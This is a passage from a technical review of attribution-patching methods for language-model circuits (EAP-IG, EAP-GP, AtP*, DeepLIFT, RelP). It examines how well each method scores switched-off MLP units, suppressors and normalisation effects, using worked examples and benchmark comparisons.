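| Country of a capital city | 61 | 92 | 94 |
| Category of a word | 46 | 56 | 67 |
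| Later year | 96 | 99 | 99 |

The headline gain of "up to 17.7%" is the 17.7-percentage-point difference in the first row. The gain depends on circuit size. With 1% of the edges, EAP-IG was slightly ahead on that task, but EAP-GP led by 23 points on subject–verb agreement. In GPT-2 XL, the two methods were usually within a few points of each other, except on word categories and small circuits for capital cities.

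The explanation is less convincing than the results. If a gradient is zero along part of a path, the output does not change there, so that part should add nothing to the integral. In the worked ReLU example, the first 40% of the path is flat, and the average slope of 0.6 is correct because it includes those zeros. Averaging over only the steep part would give a slope of 1 and a score of 5.

Flat stretches of the path waste samples. If two-fifths of the path is flat, about three of the five samples fall where the output changes. More samples should then help, but Hanna and colleagues found similar faithfulness with 3 to 50 steps, including on the task where EAP-GP gained most. The EAP-GP paper compares the two methods at five steps each, not at equal running time. On that task, EAP-GP took 232.5 seconds and EAP-IG took 49.7, so EAP-IG could have run more than 20 steps in the same time.

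Noise is another possible explanation, as in the image classifiers that *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* examined. But it can't be the full explanation here, because the edge's own gradient is near zero in the flat stretches of EAP-GP's example and so adds little noise.

A flat stretch biases EAP-IG if the activation does not change along it, as in the chain that scored 0.6 instead of 1. The zero gradients from the first 40% of that path should have no weight in the average, because $a$ has not changed yet. Conductance would correct this on the straight path, and a fair test of EAP-GP would include conductance.

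A bent path changes which components have already moved when another one switches on, so it divides joint effects differently. This may well help identify better circuits. But the paper evaluates its scores by faithfulness and by overlap with circuits that researchers found by hand. It does not compare them with measured patch effects, so the gains do not show that a bent path estimates those effects more accurately.

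The bent path fails even on the worked unit. Its initial direction comes from the gradient at the clean value, which is zero for the ReLU unit, so the path can't start. For GELU and SiLU at -2, moving left raises the output, so the path leaves the dip and goes further into the tail. Five steps of length 1 take the unit to -7, and the scores are -0.01 for GELU and -0.19 for SiLU, against true changes of about 3. In a full model, other components also supply gradients, so the path will usually move and may carry a switched-off unit across zero, but the unit itself has almost no effect on the direction.

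EAP-GP also multiplies the average gradient by the full difference between the clean and noise activations, whatever steps the path took, so its score is not a true path integral. If the path samples only steep regions, as intended, the scores will tend to be too high.

### Recomputing the nonlinearity

A finite difference needs no samples along the path between the original and new inputs. It computes the exact change in the nonlinear function's output between those inputs and uses a gradient only for the rest of the network. In AtP\*, Kramár and colleagues do this for attention queries and keys.

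A head's attention weights come from a softmax over the dot products of a query with each key. To score a query, AtP\* combines the noise query with the clean keys, recomputes the attention weights, and multiplies each weight's change by its gradient:

$$\hat I(q) = \sum_k \big(p_k^{\text{patched}} - p_k^{\text{clean}}\big)\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial p_k}$$

Suppose the metric is a token's attention weight in one head, which is 0.99, and a patch lowers the token's dot product by 6. The softmax's slope at the clean value is $0.99 \times 0.01 = 0.0099$, so attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by 0.06. Recomputing the softmax shows that it falls by 0.79, to 0.20.

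Keys are harder because each key affects every later query. Recomputing every softmax separately for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt's length. Kramár and colleagues reduce this to the square, since patching one key changes only one dot product per query. If that token's weight goes from $p$ to $p'$, the query's other weights are all multiplied by $(1-p')/(1-p)$, and $p'$ can be computed directly with a sigmoid. Correcting all queries and keys together then takes less compute than two forward passes.

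### The same correction for an MLP unit

For an MLP unit, the equivalent is the correction that Kramár and colleagues propose for edges, which recomputes the activation function. Adding it up over a component's edges gives a score for the component. Suppose that patching an earlier component changes what it adds to the residual stream by $\Delta r$. If we hold layer normalisation at its clean scale $\sigma$, the pre-activation of unit $j$ changes by $\delta_j = w_j\cdot\Delta r/\sigma$, where $w_j$ is the unit's column of $W_1$. The component's estimated effect through all the later MLP units is

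$$\hat I_{\text{MLP}}(n) = \sum_j \big[\phi(z_j + \delta_j) - \phi(z_j)\big]\,\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial a_j}$$

Its other outgoing edges, to attention heads and the final logits, also add terms to the sum. In the worked example, the sum has one term and equals the true change for all three activation functions. As with single edges, a later switched-off unit can still make a term zero.

Dividing and multiplying by $\delta_j$ shows the link to DeepLIFT:

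$$\phi(z_j + \delta_j) - \phi(z_j) = \frac{\phi(z_j + \delta_j) - \phi(z_j)}{\delta_j}\;\delta_j$$

The fraction is a secant slope that replaces $\phi'(z_j)$. It equals the average slope between the two points, so one subtraction gives the result that a path average approaches with many samples. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) proves more generally that DeepLIFT's Rescale rule is equivalent to integrated gradients applied one layer at a time. The undivided form is safer to compute because the fraction becomes unstable when $\delta_j$ is tiny. Shrikumar and colleagues suggest replacing the fraction with the ordinary gradient when that happens.

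DeepLIFT and this correction draw the secant to different endpoints. DeepLIFT uses the unit's pre-activation on the reference input, here the noise prompt. The correction uses the clean pre-activation plus the change from one component. The two agree when that component causes the whole change. In the case where excitation also falls, the secant between the prompts runs from -2 to -1 with a slope of 0, so the suppressor gets no credit. The secant for the suppressor alone runs from -2 to 2 with a slope of 0.5, giving the correct score of 2.

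A SwiGLU unit needs its whole gated product, $\text{SiLU}(g)\,u$, recomputed at the new values of both branches, which gives the exact change in output. Using a secant slope for SiLU but the ordinary gradient for the multiplication can miss most of that change. For the component that moves the gate from -2 to 3 and the up branch from 1 to 2, this estimate is 2.86, less than half of the true 5.95. The estimate is also almost zero when the gate is off and the up branch starts at zero.

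### One upstream component, or all of them

For one upstream component, the correction takes much less compute than the activation patching it replaces, though only patching is exact. In Chinchilla, multiplying $\Delta r$ by the first matrix of one MLP block takes $8{,}192 \times 32{,}768$, or about 270 million, multiplications. A component in the first layer feeds 79 later blocks, so the correction takes about 21 billion multiplications in total. A forward pass takes roughly 70 billion per token. Patching a component near the start of a 1,024-token prompt repeats nearly all of that computation for the whole prompt, which takes more than 3,000 times as many multiplications as the correction.

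Scoring every component this way takes more computation than ordinary backpropagation. Backpropagation is fast because all the components upstream of a unit share its slope, so one multiplication by $\phi'(z_j)$ is enough for all of them. Recomputation gives each component its own $\delta_j$ and therefore its own secant slope, so the work grows with the number of component-unit pairs.

If the upstream components are neurons, the analyst can multiply the weight matrices in advance. Each pair then needs one multiplication to find $\delta_j$, one evaluation of the activation function and one multiplication by the gradient. Chinchilla has about 3.4 trillion pairs of neurons in different layers, so this takes roughly a hundred times the arithmetic of a forward pass, not counting the activation function. That is still far less than 2.7 billion forward passes. Storage is the greater obstacle, because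 the combined matrices would hold 3.4 trillion numbers, 79 times as many as the MLP weights. Kramár and colleagues suggest looking for ways to compute only the largest estimates.

A compromise is to compute one secant slope per unit between the two prompts and use it for all upstream components in a single backward pass. This is DeepLIFT with the noise prompt as its reference. It takes about as much compute as attribution patching and recovers the unit in the worked example, but it misses suppressors of units that are off on both prompts. Running it first and recomputing individual slopes only for a shortlist of units would keep the computation manageable.

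No one seems to have published a test of the MLP correction's accuracy in a language model. Such a test would be worthwhile because the correction is the only method here that handles all three suppressor cases in the table without a separate path for each component.

### Benchmark results

The standard comparison of path methods is the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*, 2025). It builds circuits of increasing size from each method's scores and measures their faithfulness. The two summary scores are the area under the faithfulness curve (higher is better) and the average distance between faithfulness and 1 (lower is better).

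Path averaging improves the area score. On the benchmark's private test set, EAP-IG beat the single-gradient method in 9 of 11 combinations of model and task, and integrated gradients on activations did so in 8. EAP-IG also scored higher than the activation version in 8 of the 11, with one tie, despite needing far fewer passes. But many of these scores are above 1, and one is 3.03. A circuit can score above 1 only by outperforming the full model, which it can do by leaving out components that lower performance. A method can therefore score higher by missing suppressors.

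The distance score penalises that, and here the advantage disappears. Arora and colleagues reproduce the benchmark's results for Llama 3.1, which uses SwiGLU.

| Task | One gradient | EAP-IG | IG on activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming who receives an object | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Science questions, easy | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
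| Science questions, hard | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.37 |
| Average | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |

The single gradient has the best average of the three. These circuits consist of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a path method finds individual switched-off units. An edge into an MLP block acts through thousands of units, and those already on may give it a high enough score.

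Later entrants improved on the basic methods mostly in other ways. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition run on the benchmark, highlights combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions. Filtering should remove false positives, but it could also discard a component that matters only on the few prompts where it switches a unit on or off.

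## Do relevance propagation rules recover a switched-off unit?

Relevance propagation rules correct the sign of the estimate for the unit in the worked example but still miss most of its effect. The rules come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015 to explain image classifiers. A recent variant of attribution patching uses them in place of gradients and agrees with activation patching much better than the original does, but most of that improvement probably has little to do with switched-off units.

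### Sharing out an output

LRP takes the model's output score as a quantity of relevance and passes it back through the network one layer at a time. Each unit divides its relevance among its inputs in proportion to their contributions. In the basic rule that Sarpong and Commey describe, input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j R_j\,\frac{x_i w_{ij}}{z_j}$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of input $i$, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the unit's pre-activation, the sum of $x_i w_{ij}$ over all its inputs. The fractions for each unit add up to 1, so the total relevance stays the same from layer to layer. This conservation principle implies completeness. Because the denominator can be close to zero, some versions add a small constant to it.

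Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, bring LRP into attribution patching. They write a component's relevance as its activation times a propagation coefficient $\rho$, and use that coefficient where attribution patching uses the gradient:

$$\hat I_{\text{RelP}}(n) = (a_{\text{noise}} - a_{\text{clean}})\cdot\rho$$

The method, relevance patching (RelP), still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. *XAI for Transformers* (2022) showed that software can compute relevance with an ordinary gradient by holding certain factors constant during the backward pass, so it doesn't have to track relevance explicitly. The rules for a transformer are as follows.

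| Part of the model | Change to the backward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | Hold the scaling factor constant |
| GELU or SiLU | Hold $\Phi(z)$ or $s(z)$ constant |
| Gated product | Halve the gradient |
| Attention | Hold the attention weights constant |
| Linear layer | None, in the basic rule |

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list the attention rule but did not use it in their experiments. They used the halving rule only for models with gated blocks.

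### The constant-gate rule on the worked unit

GELU is $z\,\Phi(z)$ and SiLU is $z\,s(z)$. If the backward pass treats the second factor as a constant, the derivative is that factor. For the worked unit at $z = -2$, the factor is $s(-2) = 0.119$ for SiLU and $\Phi(-2) = 0.023$ for GELU. Multiplying each by the pre-activation difference of 5 gives the estimates in the first rows below.

| Unit | True change | Gradient estimate | Constant-gate estimate |
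|---|---|---|---|
| SiLU, -2 to 3 | 3.10 | -0.45 | 0.60 |
| GELU, -2 to 3 | 3.04 | -0.43 | 0.11 |
| ReLU, -2 to 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SiLU, -5 to 3 | 2.89 | -0.21 | 0.05 |
| GELU, -5 to 3 | 3.00 | -0.00006 | 0.000002 |
| SwiGLU, gate -8 to 3, up branch 2 | 5.72 | -0.05 | 0.007 |

The sign is now right because $\Phi$ and $s$ are never negative. But the rule assigns the SiLU unit only a fifth of its effect and the GELU unit only a twenty-seventh. If the analyst ranks units by absolute value, the GELU unit does worse under this rule than under the gradient, which gave it a score of size 0.43. The same is true of every GELU unit with a pre-activation below about -1.2 and every SiLU unit with one below about -2.2, because the constant factor there is smaller than the size of the slope. For ReLU, the factor equals the derivative, which is 0 or 1, so the rule gives the same score as the gradient.

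The rule can also give the wrong sign. If a GELU unit's input rises from -2 to -1, its output falls by 0.11 as it enters the dip. The gradient estimate is a fall of 0.09, but the constant-gate estimate is a rise of 0.02.

### Why the effect is still missing

LRP divides up a unit's current output, whereas activation patching measures what the output would become. Take a GELU unit held off by a suppressor, with $z = 3 - s$ and $s = 5$. The suppressor contributes -5 to the pre-activation and the other inputs contribute 3, so their shares of the total of -2 are 2.5 and -1.5. These shares correctly show that the suppressor dominates. But the unit's current output is only -0.046, so the suppressor receives a relevance of $2.5 \times (-0.046) = -0.11$. This implies that removing the suppressor would raise the output by 0.11, but the true rise is 3.04.

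Conservation holds exactly in this example, because the two inputs' relevances add up to the current output, -0.046. The principle guarantees only that sum, not that any input's relevance matches its patch effect. Further into the tail there is even less output to divide, and a ReLU unit that is off has none.

The constant factor $\Phi(z)$ equals $\text{GELU}(z)/z$, the slope of the secant line from the origin to the unit's current position on the curve. The constant-gate rule is therefore DeepLIFT's Rescale rule with a reference pre-activation of zero. For the worked GELU unit, the secant from the origin has a slope of 0.02, but recovering the patch effect would require the secant from the clean value to the noise value, which has a slope of 0.61.

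### Halving the gradient through a gated product

A SwiGLU unit multiplies its two branches, which causes a separate problem for conservation. With the constant-gate rule, the unit's output is $h = c\,g\,u$, where $c = s(g)$ is held constant. Multiplying each branch by its derivative and adding gives

$$g\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial g} + u\,\frac{\partial h}{\partial u} = g\,(c\,u) + u\,(c\,g) = 2h$$

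Each branch receives credit for the whole product, so the total doubles. Halving both derivatives restores the total to $h$. Arora and colleagues prove that RelP conserves the total through a gated transformer if it uses this correction and holds normalisation and attention weights constant. Without the correction, a path through ten gated blocks would get 1,024 times its proper credit, while a path that bypassed them through the residual stream would get the right amount.

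However, conservation is measured from zero, and a noise prompt rarely sets activations to zero. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the double counting with a product equal to $20X^2$. Lowering $X$ from 3 to 0 lowers the product by 180. The gradient estimate is 360, and halving it gives the correct 180. But if $X$ only falls from 3 to 2.9, the true change is 11.8, the gradient estimate is 12 and the halved estimate is 6. Halving improves the estimate when the patch removes most of the activation, but worsens it when the patch changes the activation only slightly.

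Edin and colleagues also object that halving is too coarse for single components, because it assumes that a component feeds both factors equally when it may feed mostly one. If an analyst patches only the up branch, the gradient already gives the exact answer, and halving it makes the result wrong by a factor of two.

### Giving the gate no credit

*Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs* (Arras et al., 2019) describes an older rule that avoids double counting in a different way. It applies to the products inside an LSTM, where a gate between 0 and 1 multiplies a signal. The rule assigns all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate, on the grounds that the gate has already determined how much of the signal gets through. This also conserves the total relevance.

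The constant-gate rule does the same thing inside an activation function, with $z$ as the signal and $s(z)$ or $\Phi(z)$ as the gate. The attention rule does too, with the values as the signal. We can also treat the whole SwiGLU unit this way, with the up branch as the signal and SiLU of the gate branch as the gate. The next table compares the rules on the earlier example, where the gate branch goes from -2 to 3 and the up branch from 1 to 2.

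| What the analyst patches | Patch effect | Gradient | Constant gate and halving | Signal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate branch | 3.10 | -0.45 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Up branch | -0.24 | -0.24 | -0.12 | -0.24 |
| Component that feeds both | 5.95 | -0.69 | 0.18 | -0.24 |

None of the three methods comes close to the true effect of the component that feeds both branches. The signal-only rule is the least suitable for finding suppressors that act through a gate, because it gives the gate zero credit even where the gate's curve is steep.

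Experiments by Jantsch and colleagues also suggest that discarding the gate is a mistake when scoring individual components. Their method divides credit between the two branches with adjustable weights, and does the same for queries, keys and values in attention. On a set of factual sentences, it ranked heads and neurons best with about 80% of the weight on gates, queries and keys, and the rankings got sharply worse as weight moved towards the signal. A more even split worked best for ranking input words. But the method replaces the gate's slope with its activation divided by its pre-activation, as the constant-gate rule does, so a gate at -8 would still pass back almost nothing.

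### How well RelP matches activation patching

RelP's results are surprisingly good given these failures. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 sentence pairs in which one person gives something to another, with the two names swapped in the noise prompt. They patched the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs, and calculated how closely each method's scores correlated with the effects of patching.

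| Model | MLP outputs: gradient | MLP outputs: RelP | Residual stream: gradient | Residual stream: RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
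| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's gains for attention outputs were mostly small, and in GPT-2 Small the gradient did slightly better. At all three sites, RelP was weakest on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested.

Flat units inside a patched MLP block can't affect these scores, so any error arises later in the network, where flat MLP units are one of several possible causes.

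### Which rule produces the gain?

In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, RelP differs from an ordinary gradient only in holding the normalisation factor constant and applying the constant-gate rule to GELU. The models have no gated products, RelP leaves attention unchanged, and its rule for linear layers is the same as the gradient. The constant normalisation factor, the GELU rule, or the combination must therefore account for the jump from 0.006 to 0.956 in GPT-2 Large. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't test the two changes separately.

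Normalisation is the more likely cause of the missing credit. Scaling a vector up or down doesn't change its normalised version, so if we multiply each entry by its gradient through the normalisation and add up the results, the total is zero (apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the denominator). The total credit therefore disappears at every normalisation layer, whatever the activation function. Treating the factor that the layer divides by as a constant when computing the gradient restores the credit.

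A small example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the stream has two entries, 10 and 1, and the model divides by the length of the vector, so the first entry becomes 0.995. Patching the original entry to 0 lowers the normalized value by 0.995. The gradient predicts a fall of only 0.01, because the change in length almost cancels the effect of a small change in the entry. If the gradient calculation treats the length as constant, the estimate matches the true fall of 0.995 exactly.

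This is also saturation, but in a component that currently supplies most of the output. Sharing out the current output works well for that component but fails for a switched-off unit, which has almost no output to share. The normalisation rule isn't always right. If the first entry falls only to 5, its normalised value falls by 0.014, but the rule predicts a fall of 0.50.

The constant-gate rule can change each unit's coefficient only slightly. For GELU, the slope and $\Phi(z)$ differ by $z\,\varphi(z)$, which never exceeds 0.24 in magnitude. For SiLU, the limit is 0.22. The worked GELU unit would need a correction of 0.69. Small changes across thousands of units could still matter, especially by removing the negative slopes around the dip, but they would reduce noise without recovering any unit that a patch switches on.

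The closest thing to a direct test is an ablation by Edin and colleagues. During the backward pass, their method, GIM, holds the normalisation factor constant, halves the gradient through products and flattens the attention softmax. It does not change the slopes of activation functions. They used it to rank words in a prompt, then measured how far the model's confidence fell when they removed the highest-ranked words. The table gives the average score over their six datasets, and higher is better.

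| Model | Full method | Without constant normalisation | Without halving | Without the softmax change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.21 | 0.54 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

Most of the performance comes from halving and constant normalisation, although Qwen2.5 3B scored better on this measure without constant normalisation. Large gains are therefore possible without an activation rule. DeepLIFT, which does replace activation slopes with secants, scored well below GIM in nearly every comparison.

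The ablation is limited evidence about RelP because it concerns input words rather than internal components, and because halving applies to two products in attention as well as the gated product in the MLP. A better test would run RelP on GPT-2 Large with each of its two changes alone, which would take only two more backward passes per prompt pair.

### What a high correlation can hide

If RelP assigns almost no credit to switched-off units but correlates at 0.95 or more with activation patching in most models, those units probably contribute little to the effects in this benchmark. That may be because swapping two names switches on few important units, or because whole MLP blocks act mostly through units that are already on. Only the lower correlation for Qwen2-7B is consistent with a large contribution, and attention or normalisation could explain it equally well.

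However, a correlation is a poor test for individual false negatives. Suppose that among 100 components one has an effect of 10, another has an effect of 3 and the rest have none. A method that misses the second component entirely but scores the others correctly has a correlation of 0.96 with the true effects, about the same as RelP's result for GPT-2 Large. Similarly, a few large overestimates could bring attribution patching's correlation close to zero, so 0.006 doesn't mean that all its scores are useless.

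### Circuits of individual neurons

Arora and colleagues applied RelP to individual neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, using pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent". They ranked neurons on 300 pairs, kept the highest-scoring ones, and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect circuits. The model still preferred the right verb when only those neurons were intact, and this preference nearly disappeared when the researchers removed them.

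Much of this success came from the choice of site. Earlier studies had usually scored the entries of an MLP block's output. Switching to the gated products made circuits about 100 times smaller, even with integrated gradients. RelP then made them smaller still and closed the remaining gap with circuits built from learned features, using one backward pass instead of ten. But a method can find 200 important neurons at this site and still miss the components that switch them on or off.

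Some of their other circuits use no noise prompt. To trace how the model gets from Dallas to Texas to Austin, they multiplied each neuron's current activation by its coefficient and kept neurons that supplied at least 0.5% of the output score. Across 50 questions about state capitals, turning down just one of these neurons changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases. But this filter excludes neurons whose output is near zero and neurons that lower the output score.

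RelP's advantage also shrinks on coarser components. On the *MIB* circuits for Llama 3.1, its average distance from perfect faithfulness was 0.08, the same as the single gradient's, even though Arora and colleagues reported only their best-performing version of RelP.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares RelP with EAP-IG on five models and six tasks, and its results give further reason for caution about reading too much into any one method's circuits. The two methods' rankings of components on the same example had an average correlation of only 0.36. Of the neurons that appeared in either method's circuit for the same task, only 16% appeared in both. The study doesn't compare the scores with individual patch effects, so it can't show which method was more accurate.

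Neuron circuits also varied a great deal between examples. With RelP, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only 4.5% of the circuit for any one example. Li and Subramani still found that removing these recurring neurons usually harmed the task they came from far more than other tasks. The exception was the task of naming who receives an object, where removing the neuron circuit left accuracy unchanged. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had validated RelP for larger components on that same task.
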